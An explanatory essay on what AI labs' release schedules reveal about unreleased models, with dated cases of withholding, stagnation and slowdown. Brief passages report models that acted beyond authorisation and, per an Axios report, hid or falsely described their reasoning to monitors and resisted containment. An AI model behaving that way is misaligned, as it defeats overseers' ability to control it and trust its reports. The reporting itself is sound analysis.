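# What an AI lab's release pace reveals about its unreleased models

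## What does a lab's release schedule show, and what does it leave out?

An AI lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains large AI models. Its release schedule is the series of dates on which it makes new models or products available to people outside the company, and its release cadence is how often it does so. These dates are public, but it is much harder to find out what a lab has trained and not released. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, says public knowledge of how labs develop their most advanced models is limited, particularly for systems that only the company itself uses. So people try to infer from the release dates what a lab has not released. If a lab goes eight months without a new flagship model (the most capable general model it offers), it may be holding back a better one, or it may have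 tried to build one and failed.

Much of the interest in this question comes from a worry that AI systems could come to build better AI systems with little human help, which could make progress very fast. Labs already use AI for some of their own engineering. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a forum essay whose author warns that it may not be rigorous, argues that a company could keep such a period of rapid progress, known as an intelligence explosion, secret and leave everyone else out of some very large decisions. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 participants gave a clear answer when asked whether labs would release models capable of doing AI research. Ten expected labs to keep the models internal, and four expected public deployment. If those ten forecasts are right, the public may have little besides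 release dates to go on.

### From training run to retirement

A general-purpose model starts with pretraining. The developer feeds the model an enormous amount of text, images and other data, and an algorithm gradually adjusts the model's internal settings, called weights, until it has picked up the patterns in the data. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The lab decides how long to train, within the limits of its chips and budget. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but does not yet behave like a useful assistant. Outsiders see almost nothing of this stage. They may know that a data centre exists without knowing what is running in it, and labs have reason to keep that private. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock,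 Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists news of a pretraining run well before release among the sensitive facts that disclosure could give competitors.

Post-training comes next and turns the base model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score can come from human preferences or from an automatic check that a proof or program is correct. Developers typically alternate between training and testing until the results meet their specification or they decide to stop, so the stage has no fixed length. Outsiders can't see this stage either. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, improvements since early 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for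 longer when they answer, rather than from size alone. A lab can therefore release a noticeably better model without a new pretraining run, so outsiders can't work out how many pretraining runs it has done from its number of releases.

Staff often begin using a model before its training is over. Internal deployment here means a developer's use of a model for its own work, whether or not outsiders can also use it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) limits the term to systems available only inside the organisation that made them, while Charnock and colleagues deliberately include models that are also available outside, because a lab may do its most sensitive work with a model it also sells. The wider definition is better for reading a release schedule because it separates whether the lab is using a model from whether the public can. A model is unreleased if the public cannot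 use it, even if a few selected outsiders have access.

A lab decides how long to use a model internally before releasing it. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) puts this period at months for the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, Pistillo (2026) points out that a lab can also keep a model for internal use permanently, and he considers it an open question whether the European Union's AI Act covers internal deployment at all. Outsiders usually learn the dates of internal use afterwards, if at all. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a document describing the model and the tests Anthropic ran on it, is dated 7 April and says that an early version became available to staff on 24 February. The public release schedule did not show the model during those six weeks, although Anthropic's employees were already using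 it.

Safety testing overlaps with all this. Developers save snapshots of a model during training and test some of them for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, and for a tendency to act against instructions. Outside groups may also take part; Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to several, including government organisations. How long testing takes depends largely on the company's own rules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for instance, requires stronger safeguards during development and before release once a model reaches its "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that, by its own judgement, its model Astra had reached that level and the safeguards it had added were good enough for release. Governments can also delay a release. In *AI #176 Part 2*, the newsletter writer thezvi quoted a July 2026 press report that the White House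 was using emergency powers to stall the most advanced models. Outsiders can usually read the test results in the system card, but they seldom learn when testing began.

A restricted release may follow, giving access only to chosen customers or testers. This stage is partly visible, because the company may announce it or the customers may talk about it. The lab again mostly decides how long it lasts. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to partner organisations for defensive security work, though according to the model's system card, the company's own safety policy had not required it to hold the model back from general sale. A single model can also be in general and restricted release at once. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model as Fable 5, for general use with extra safeguards in risky fields, and as Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners with the relevant safeguards lifted.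 Whether a lab has released a model may therefore depend on which users and which abilities are meant.

At general release, the date that everyone sees, ordinary customers can start using the model and independent testers can measure it. The lab has strong commercial reasons to get here quickly. In a passage reposted by Willison (2026), the policy writer Dean W. Ball argues that once a model falls behind the frontier, competitors appear and margins shrink, so each week of delay shortens the already brief period in which the lab can make its money back. After release, the developer keeps adjusting the product, often by fine-tuning it further without repeating pretraining. Eventually it retires the model, meaning that it stops offering it. The lab picks that date too and normally makes it public, because customers whose software depends on the old model need time to switch.

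### Three schedules on one calendar

A list of a lab's launches in a year mixes at least three kinds of release. New flagship models go through the long process described above. Smaller or updated versions of an existing model take much less work, and product features may not need a new model at all.

Some updated versions are the same base model after more post-training. Many small ones come from distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller or cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that distillation cannot directly advance the frontier, because it needs a stronger model. It can still produce a steady supply of public models while the strong one stays inside the lab. One participant in *AI Researchers' Views* expected labs to train a large base model, withhold it partly because of the cost and partly because rivals could distil it,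 and then distil it themselves into the cheaper models that customers use. But a "mini" model may just be a smaller version of a flagship that is already public. Outsiders cannot tell which from the launch unless the developer discloses which model it distilled.

Labs also release features on a separate schedule from models. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software, and OpenAI can change that system at any time. In May 2026, thezvi called the week a lull in *AI #168* and remarked that the models were "getting improved internally". The same issue listed a faster mode for Claude Opus 4.7 and new features in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so features were still arriving at a normal pace despite the quiet week for flagship models. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*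 argues that labs may find it more profitable to sell products built with their best models than to sell the models themselves. In that case, flagship releases could stop altogether while new features kept coming.

Version numbers don't measure how much a model has improved, since the lab chooses them. A common measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. It combines scores from 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number, giving more credit for success on harder benchmarks. A score is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores, because Epoch AI set the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, at 150. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score, so a model whose results the lab doesn't share has none.

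### Why a silence has several possible causes

A gap between flagship releases can reflect withholding, stagnation or deliberate slowdown. Withholding means that a developer has a working model but doesn't release it, for any reason, such as danger, running costs, a government's request or the wish to keep a good tool away from rivals. Stagnation means that releases slow because attempts to build a better model are failing or yielding little. Deliberate slowdown means that a developer chooses to pause or delay the training itself. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives an example of deliberate slowdown. It says the company paused certain frontier training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and held some larger reinforcement learning runs back for longer. OpenAI had written in August that meeting new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to OpenAI's frontier research".

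A lab might release a flagship model in January and the next in November for several reasons. It might have finished a much better model in May, which its staff have used ever since. It might have finished two disappointing training runs over the summer. Or it might have paused a run that was going well for ten weeks while engineers rebuilt the security around it. In all three cases, customers in August have the January model, along with smaller versions and new features, which need only that model and a product team.

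The three labs differ in their public-internal gap, which is how far a developer's best internal model is ahead of its best public one, in months or in capability. The gap grows when a lab withholds models. It is small when a lab has stagnated, because the lab has little that it hasn't released. A deliberate slowdown tends to stop the gap from growing, but the lab still has whatever it built before the slowdown. The release calendar records only release dates, so it doesn't show these differences.

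Real cases are less clear-cut than the imagined one. OpenAI delayed parts of both the development and the release of Astra, so slowdown and withholding happened in the same few weeks. It is also hard to tell when a model is late. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that the release timing had already been unclear, so the pause might delay a date that nobody outside the lab knew. Every model that works also spends some time unreleased while its makers test it, which counts as withholding under the definition above. Withholding matters only when it lasts longer than testing would explain, and people at the lab are best placed to judge that.

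### Why fast shipping is ambiguous too

A lab that launches something every few days may be using AI to write its software. It might also have hired more people, cleared a backlog of finished work, or distilled one good model into five sizes. Or it might have started releasing small improvements as they arrive instead of saving them up for one large launch.

The number of releases can be a poor guide to a lab's rate of progress. Suppose a lab's best model improves by 12 ECI points a year. The lab could deliver that as two releases of 6 points or six releases of 2, so its release count could triple without any change in its rate of progress. Now suppose AI doubles that rate to 24 points a year, but the lab still makes two releases a year. Each release will be twice as large, provided that the lab releases its best work. According to a comment under *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*,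 if capabilities speed up while cadence stays the same, progress that is fairly smooth inside the company will look more like a series of jumps from outside.

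## When have labs held back working models, and for how long?

Here are ten models with enough public dates to measure how long a lab used a working version before the public could. The day count runs from the first known internal use to general release, and it is a minimum for models still unreleased. A dash marks a missing date.

| Model | First known internal use | First public sign | Restricted release | General release | Days | Reason given |
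|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About September 2022 | — | — | March 2023 | About 180 | Safety work |
| o1 | By November 2023, as "Q*" | November 2023 | — | September 2024 | About 300 | — |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | By July 2025 | July 2025 | — | — | — | — |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 7 April 2026 | None | 42 to restricted release | Misuse in cyberattacks |
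| Claude Fable 5 | — | 9 June 2026 | 9 June 2026, as Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026, suspended 12 June, later restored | 105 if counted from Mythos Preview | Safeguards not ready, then a US government directive |
| GPT-5.6 | — | — | — | Not by late June 2026 | — | US government restriction |
| GPT-6 Astra | By 7 August 2026 | By 7 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 | In the days after 3 September 2026 | At least 27 | Misuse in cyberattacks |
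| GPT-6.1 Astra | By September 2026 | 28 September 2026 | — | None | No release | Failed internal safety tests |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | By September 2026 | September 2026 | — | Not by 24 November 2026 | At least 49 | — |
| Claude "research" version | About early October 2026 | 20 November 2026 | — | Not by 24 November 2026 | At least 51 | — |

### Delays before 2026

GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI six months before its public release in March 2023, according to OpenAI's system card, which Pistillo cites. In *How useful is the information you get*, an essay from the safety research group Redwood Research, Buck and Anders count about seven months from the end of pretraining. The two figures are consistent if post-training took roughly the first month. OpenAI later said it had spent more than six months making the model safer. ChatGPT, released in the middle of this period in November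 2022, looked like OpenAI's newest work but ran on an older, weaker model than the one staff already had.

The longest delay is for o1, the first of OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Buck and Anders say OpenAI kept it secret for ten months, counting from November 2023, when a project known as Q* already existed, to the release in September 2024. That probably overstates how long OpenAI had a finished model, since a project can run for months before it produces anything ready to sell. But OpenAI's staff did know about the method well before outsiders.

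In August 2025 OpenAI launched its flagship GPT-5 while holding back a model that was better at mathematics and had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI Frontiers reported at the time that this second model would not come out for months. A launch is therefore weak evidence that a lab has released everything it has. The withheld model may not have been better overall, since it could have been slower, more expensive or worse than GPT-5 at ordinary work.

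Shorter delays are routine. Pistillo quotes system cards in which Anthropic and OpenAI describe using Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 internally before release. Anthropic gave staff several snapshots of Opus 4.6 late in training, and more of them used it over time. When internal use grows gradually like this, it has no single start date, so a count of the days before release could be off by weeks even when the lab is open about it.

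### Claude Mythos Preview and the 105 days

Early training results suggested to Anthropic that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. For the first time, the company held a 24-hour alignment review, a check on whether the model might damage internal systems, before letting staff use it widely. The model passed, and wide internal use began on 24 February 2026. In further tests, it found and exploited zero-days (previously unreported flaws) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

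On 7 April, 42 days after staff got the model, Anthropic published the system card and began Project Glasswing, a restricted release to partners that maintain important software. Anthropic had never before published a system card for a model that it wasn't putting on general sale. According to thezvi in *Claude Mythos*, the last comparable case was GPT-2, which OpenAI at first kept from the public in 2019. He thinks OpenAI acted out of general caution about a model that turned out to be harmless, whereas Anthropic could point to specific things that Mythos Preview could do.

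Fable 5 launched on 9 June, 105 days after 24 February, but those 105 days are not the delay for Mythos Preview, because Fable 5 is a different model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that "the underlying model for Mythos and Fable 5 is the same", but "Mythos" there refers to Mythos 5, a newer model that Anthropic launched on the same day. In its launch announcement, Anthropic calls Mythos 5 an upgrade to Mythos Preview, comparable or somewhat stronger in most cases, at less than half the price.

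Fable 5 should not count as the release of Mythos Preview, which never went on general sale. The 105 days run from the first internal use of Mythos Preview to the general release of its successor, Fable 5. Fable 5's own delay would start on the day staff first used it, which the launch announcement doesn't give.

The 105 days still measure how long the public waited for a model about as good as Mythos Preview, but only for some abilities. When a request to Fable 5 concerns cybersecurity, or most of biology and chemistry, separate AI systems called classifiers pass it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says more than 95% of sessions involve no such hand-over, so for most work the wait ended on 9 June. But ordinary customers that day still got Opus 4.8 for hacking, the ability that had led Anthropic to hold back Mythos Preview.

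Bike4Mind's archive page *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* records that access to both models stopped on 12 June, three days after launch, following a US government export-control directive. Anthropic later restored access. About four months after 24 February, *Beware delaying public deployment*, from the forecasters' newsletter AI Futures Notes, still listed Mythos as a model that Anthropic was keeping from the public. It treated Fable 5 as a separate case, which is the right way to count if the question is about one particular model.

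Outsiders knew about Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's best model, much sooner than they could use anything like it. Buck and Anders say Anthropic published test results one month after internal use began, though by the system card's dates it was 42 days. In June, outsiders were still waiting to use the model for their own work.

Anthropic has since kept releasing separate general and restricted versions of its models. On 1 September it released Fable 5.1 for everyone and Mythos 5.1 for approved users. In the system card, Anthropic described this as the practice it had followed with earlier models of the class. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Announcements* page. With each pair, most customers got the new model on launch day without its full abilities in hacking or biology, a restriction that can't be seen from a release calendar listing the three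 launches.

### GPT-5.6 and the two Astra models

Much less is publicly known about GPT-5.6. In late June 2026, AI Futures Notes said the US government was restricting it from public deployment, but did not say when the restriction began or how long it would last. The evidence is thin, but the case would matter a good deal because a government restriction can cause a gap in a lab's releases even when nothing is wrong with its research.

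GPT-6 Astra has firmer dates. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) that OpenAI said on 7 August it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, so staff must already have been using some version of it. According to OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a limited set of organisations got access from 3 September, with paying ChatGPT users and developers to follow over the coming days. OpenAI therefore had a working version at least 27 days before the first release. The actual gap is longer by an unknown amount, because 7 August is only the latest date on which internal work could have begun. As with Fable 5, the public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

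OpenAI then planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but decided not to. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), published on 28 September, says that the model sometimes did things it was not authorised to do. It's debatable whether this counts as withholding a working model. GPT-6.1 Astra was good enough for OpenAI to plan a launch around it. But a lab that can't make its newest model stay within its instructions has a development problem that looks a little like stagnation, even if the model's abilities are still improving.

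GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, 50 days after that news, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), which takes its dates from the developers' own pages. OpenAI may have repaired GPT-6.1 Astra and renamed it, or dropped it and released a different model. Without the newspaper report, outsiders would have seen only two Astra launches 75 days apart, a gap unlikely to raise suspicion.

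### How good is the evidence for each reason?

Safety testing is the reason labs give most often, and there is evidence of some of it from outside the companies. Anthropic let outside groups test Mythos Preview and paid outsiders to attack Fable 5's safeguards before launch. The paid testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that would get past the safeguards on any topic, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short first test. Outsiders can't check whether the testing needed all the time that Anthropic took. There is less evidence for GPT-4 and GPT-6.1 Astra. Only OpenAI's statement supports the claim that safety work filled the six months before GPT-4's release, and the results that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra came from internal tests.

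The claim that a model is too useful to criminals is best supported in the Mythos case, because partner organisations had the model and could see what it did to their own software. Their experience supports Anthropic's description of the model but doesn't prove that danger was the main motive for restricting it, and people who accept the description can still disagree with the decision. AI Futures Notes says that models at the level of Mythos pose quite a low risk of catastrophe and that Anthropic should probably have released Mythos soon after training. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI made the "Critical" judgement itself.

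Government restriction is the easiest reason to confirm for Fable 5, because customers lost access on a known date and Anthropic posted a notice. It is also a poor example of a lab hoarding its best work, since Anthropic had already released the model and wanted to keep selling it. The only evidence that the government restricted GPT-5.6 is one mention in AI Futures Notes.

No lab gave the cost of serving customers as its reason for withholding any of these models, but prices suggest that it may have played a part with Mythos Preview. Anthropic priced Fable 5 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). It called that less than half the price of Mythos Preview, which must therefore have been priced above $20 and $100. Anthropic was short of computing capacity even with the cheaper model. It included Fable 5 in ordinary subscriptions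 only until 22 June, after which subscribers would have to pay extra until there was enough capacity to bring it back. Anthropic would therefore probably have struggled to offer a more expensive model to everyone in April, regardless of the risk that hackers would misuse it. This inference rests on the models' prices, which are not the same as the cost of running them.

Commercial advantage is the reason labs are least likely to admit to for holding back a model, and the evidence for it is all indirect. One of Fable 5's classifiers looks for customers who seem to be distilling the model to train a rival, and Anthropic says it has caught large-scale attempts before. Anthropic says it worries that copies would lack safeguards, but any company has a commercial reason to stop competitors from copying its product. Buck and Anders say OpenAI was secretive at first about using reinforcement learning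 to train models that reason step by step, the method behind o1. They also think competition now pushes labs to release sooner, and that OpenAI probably can't hold back a leading model for seven months as it did with GPT-4.

### What unreleased models have done in public

Labs sometimes publish a model's results without letting anyone else use the model. Most of the striking examples are in mathematics, where outsiders can check a result without access to the system that found it.

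In August 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had improved a long-standing result connected with the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Anthropic had set the model to work on proving the hypothesis itself, and the smaller result came out of that failed attempt. Two of the company's mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, examined the work, and Anthropic says that Claude and another employee also wrote it in Lean, a programming language for computer-checkable proofs. Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September, so the unreleased model may have been a product a few weeks from launch.

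In September, OpenAI said that a model had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery*, citing *The Guardian*, reports that OpenAI used a non-public version of its tools, and that the effort involved $15 million and 10,000 AI systems. The proof appeared correct to mathematicians, but they had not fully vetted it by 20 November, according to AFP's *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*. OpenAI denied wrongdoing in a dispute over who deserved credit.

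OpenAI followed this on 6 October with 722 mathematics manuscripts from the same unreleased model. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) that many came with Lean proofs, and that OpenAI warned of possible errors in the results without them. It will be some time before anyone knows how many of the manuscripts are both correct and interesting.

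On 20 November Alpöge published a four-page note in which he said he believed he had proved the Riemann hypothesis itself with Claude, along with about 17 million lines of Lean code containing the proof. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he used an internal version of Claude. He had finished late on 15 November and asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about announcing it, because the company was about to sell shares to the public for the first time. The announcement came the day after trading began. Anthropic did not reply to the Associated Press (*Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, 2026) and declined to comment to Bloomberg (Eisenstadt and Metz, *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*).

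The checking went quickly. On 21 November two organisations behind Lean and its standard library, Mathlib, certified both the statement and the proof. The statement needed checking because even a flawless proof is no use if the code defines the problem slightly wrongly. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's version of the hypothesis. Several proof checkers then went through the argument. They worked from an inert copy so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Some of the checkers were written in different programming languages, which helps because a bug in one is unlikely to turn up in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician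 at MIT, told Eisenstadt and Metz that he had verified the proof on his own computer and knew of at least three other verifications.

The certificate covers the classical hypothesis. Alpöge also claims to have proved a broader version, the generalised Riemann hypothesis for a family of functions related to the original one, but the organisations' statement doesn't mention it. Nobody yet fully understands the proof, including Alpöge, who says he has not mastered all of its mathematics. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution, and its rules require publication in a peer-reviewed journal and two years of scrutiny. In early December the institute had not decided whether to award the prize, and its president said the rules predate the age of AI.

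The proof is almost certainly correct, but it is less clear what we can infer from it about the gap between Anthropic's public and internal models. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its axioms, but it can't show which model found the argument, how much the human contributed, or whether Fable 5.2 could have done the same with equal computing. Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach before Claude went beyond what he could follow. He is also an employee with years of relevant expertise and, presumably, more computing time than ordinary customers. A fair test would give the public model to an equally skilled mathematician with an equal budget. OpenAI's result has the same weakness, and the reported $15 million makes it worse, because heavy spending can make a slightly better model look much better.

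If Alpöge used the same version of Claude throughout his work on the proof, Anthropic had been using that model for at least 51 days by 24 November, when Axios still described it as unreleased. Business Today reports that he worked with Claude for about six weeks, so the work began in early October if it ended on 15 November. Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 during those 51 days.

### The Axios report of November 2026

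The fullest statement of the claim that labs are holding back much stronger models is a 24 November Axios report, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026). Mills reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than anything they had released, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. Sources said the models had been difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. Some had hidden their reasoning or given a false account of it to the people monitoring them. People inside the companies were debating whether to stop releasing the most advanced models and keep them for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all. Mills also reports that the models had not yet far surpassed human intellect in virtually every field, which AI leaders have long predicted will happen.

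Mills attributes this to more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, some inside the companies and some outside. Having so many sources makes outright invention unlikely, but readers can't tell how many had used the models themselves, or how the sources divided between the two companies. Employees who are frightened by what they have seen may be more willing to talk to a reporter than colleagues who aren't. The report also gives no test score or number of months to quantify "far more powerful", so readers can't tell how large the gap is.

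In reply, an OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that a model can still be dangerous when only the company's own staff use it. Anthropic might therefore choose to move more slowly, the spokesperson added, even at a cost to itself. The spokesperson also mentioned delays to pretraining, presumably the six-week postponement that HotNews' *Anthropic amână lansarea noilor modele AI pentru măsuri de siguranță suplimentară* describes. Delaying pretraining is different from withholding a working model. Neither spokesperson denied that stronger models exist. This is some evidence that they do, but a company has little reason to deny having a better product on the way, especially in the week after its shares go on sale.

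When the report appeared, Fable 5.2 had been out for 15 days and GPT-6.2 Astra for a week. TecAdmin called November one of the busiest months yet for frontier models. If the sources are right, two labs were releasing flagship models quickly while holding back much better ones, which makes release dates a less reliable measure of what a lab has.

### How many months ahead are the labs?

Very few people have estimated the usual gap. The most careful attempt is an essay by Buck and Anders, which gives Buck's views. Buck imagines choosing between a job at a frontier lab, with access to its private information, and a crystal ball that shows him what he would otherwise learn over the next few months. He asks how far ahead the crystal ball would have to show him to be as useful as the job. His median guess is 2.5 months. He says this is close to the median view of the lab employees he has asked,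 and that he would like to see a proper survey.

That figure is easy to misuse because it measures the value of inside information to someone working on AI safety. Buck thinks the most valuable part is about how labs train models to behave and how the organisations work, followed by early knowledge of what new models can do. He is unusually well connected and hears a lot of gossip, so an ordinary reader would be further behind. He argues that insiders' lead on capabilities is smaller than the figure suggests, because labs now release models fairly soon after training and testing them, so staff don't learn about new capabilities much sooner than outsiders do.

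By contrast, Ashwin Acharya and Oscar Delaney wrote in AI Frontiers in 2025, for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, that labs increasingly keep hidden models that are considerably ahead of the public ones. They put the gap in months but don't say how many, and their first example is the olympiad model. A year later, Mills' sources described a gap that sounds even larger.

These sources conflict partly because they measure different things. Buck and Anders ask how much a person would learn inside a lab, which is different from how much access they would gain. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, for example, gave outsiders detailed results for a model they couldn't use. Acharya and Delaney mean the best ability that exists anywhere in the lab, even in an experimental model that few employees use. The sources also disagree about the trend. Buck expects competition to shorten the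 delay for now, though this could reverse if one company pulls far ahead, while AI Frontiers already reported more capability staying inside labs.

The dated cases fit Buck's view better up to the spring of 2026, and less well after that. OpenAI held back GPT-4 for six or seven months and o1 for up to ten. The delay for Mythos Preview was shorter, with 42 days before outsiders heard about it and 105 before they could use something like it. Since then, OpenAI has shelved a finished flagship model, and both companies have published results from models that they still had not released weeks later. A usual gap of two to four months in late 2026 would be consistent with these cases, but so would a longer one, because several of the counts are only minimums.

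The known cases are also a biased sample. Labs announced most of them, and a lab has good reasons to announce that it is holding back a dangerous model or that an unreleased one has proved a famous theorem. It has no reason to mention a model that it keeps because serving it to customers would cost too much, or because it wants sole use of it. Delays for those reasons could be longer or shorter than the ones in the table.

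The size of the capability gap depends on how fast models are improving as well as how long they are held back. If a lab's best model improves by 12 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a delay of 105 days leaves the public about 3.5 points behind. At twice that rate of progress, the same delay leaves the public about 7 points behind. Buck and Anders make the same point about their own estimate, warning that two months of private knowledge would matter far more during an intelligence explosion than it does now.

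## When has a gap meant that development itself had slowed?

Sometimes a lab releases nothing for a while because development has slowed. The longest gaps of this kind have come from stagnation. Deliberate slowdowns have so far lasted only weeks, so they barely show on a release calendar, and outsiders learned of them mostly because the companies announced them.

### Meta's year between flagships

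In April 2025 Meta released two models in its Llama 4 family and announced a third, Behemoth, which was much larger and still in training. Meta had already distilled Behemoth to improve the two smaller models. In May *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta had postponed Behemoth because its engineers were struggling to make it much better than earlier models. The two released models had also been poorly received, so many outsiders concluded that Meta was stuck.

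Meta never released Behemoth. In June 2025 it invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new AI group. Meta's next flagship model, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026, a year after Llama 4, and belonged to a new model family. It brought Meta close to the leading labs but still behind them, and Meta acknowledged that it needed to improve in programming.

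Meta's Behemoth shows that a lab with an unreleased model isn't necessarily hiding a breakthrough. Throughout the summer of 2025, Meta had this very large, expensive model, which worked well enough to help train smaller models, but Meta didn't think it was worth releasing.

### DeepSeek's wait for V4 and Google's missing Pro model

The Chinese lab DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 for R1, a reasoning model built on V3, which it had released the month before. Many people expected a successor within months, but for the rest of the year DeepSeek released only updated versions of V3 and R1. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei chips, run into persistent technical failures and gone back to Nvidia chips for training. V4 came out in April 2026, about 16 months after V3.

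Outsiders' view that DeepSeek was having trouble holds up fairly well, though the explanation about chips came from unnamed sources. V4 did not catch up with the leading American labs. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still put them ahead of Chinese models, though rarely by more than 6 to 12 months. But DeepSeek's updates to V3 had kept improving during the gap, so the lab had not stopped making progress.

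Google's case is harder to judge. It shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro, which left the top of its range without a new model for months in 2026, but it kept releasing cheaper Flash models and had reached version 3.8 by early September. The gap in Pro releases alone would have suggested that Google's development had stalled, even though the total number of Gemini launches looked normal.

Google's next generation then arrived quickly, with four Gemini 4 models released between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of news commentary and a fairly weak source. Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on a coding index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. If so, Google had caught up on at least that measure. Google may have shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro because the model disappointed, or because Gemini 4 was progressing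 well enough to make it pointless, and the release dates fit both explanations.

### The "wall" of late 2024

In November 2024, *The Information* reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg followed with similar reports about Google and about Anthropic, whose Claude 3.5 Opus was late. Many readers concluded that AI progress had stalled. For years, labs had made models better by pretraining them on more data with more computing power, and that method no longer seemed to be producing large gains.

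OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. It charged developers $75 per million input tokens, 30 times its price for GPT-4o, and few customers found the model that much more useful. The reports about Orion were therefore broadly right. But the larger conclusion that development had slowed was already doubtful by then, because OpenAI had released the reasoning model o1 in September 2024 and announced a much stronger successor, o3, about six weeks after the first Orion story.

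OpenAI had improved o1 and o3 mainly through reinforcement learning and by letting them work longer on each answer, neither of which required a better pretrained model. o1, o3 and o4-mini were all built on GPT-4o, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*. OpenAI was getting large gains from an old base model while its new one was disappointing people. An outsider who followed only the GPT series would have seen stagnation and missed the very fast progress of the reasoning models.

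Two years later OpenAI published figures that give outsiders some way to check the story. On 22 November 2026 its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, disclosed how well the company's base models predict text and code held out from training. The measure is log-perplexity, and lower is better. To calculate it, as Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, one takes the probability that the model gave to each correct next token, takes the negative natural logarithm, and averages the results:

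log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here N is the number of tokens and p is the probability that the model gave to each correct one. A model that gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 scores 0.69 on that token, and one that gives it 0.1 scores 2.30. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for OpenAI's strongest recent models. These scores mean that GPT-3.5 gave the correct next token a probability of about 37% on (geometric) average, GPT-4 about 40%, and a model at 0.8 about 45%. OpenAI says that major abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8, even though these differences look small.

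In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) finds little difference on OpenAI's perplexity chart between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning. The exception is GPT-4.5 (Orion), a disappointing model that scored about as well as GPT-5.5 did in 2026. So Orion was an advance in pretraining, but it was too large and expensive to be much use as a product.

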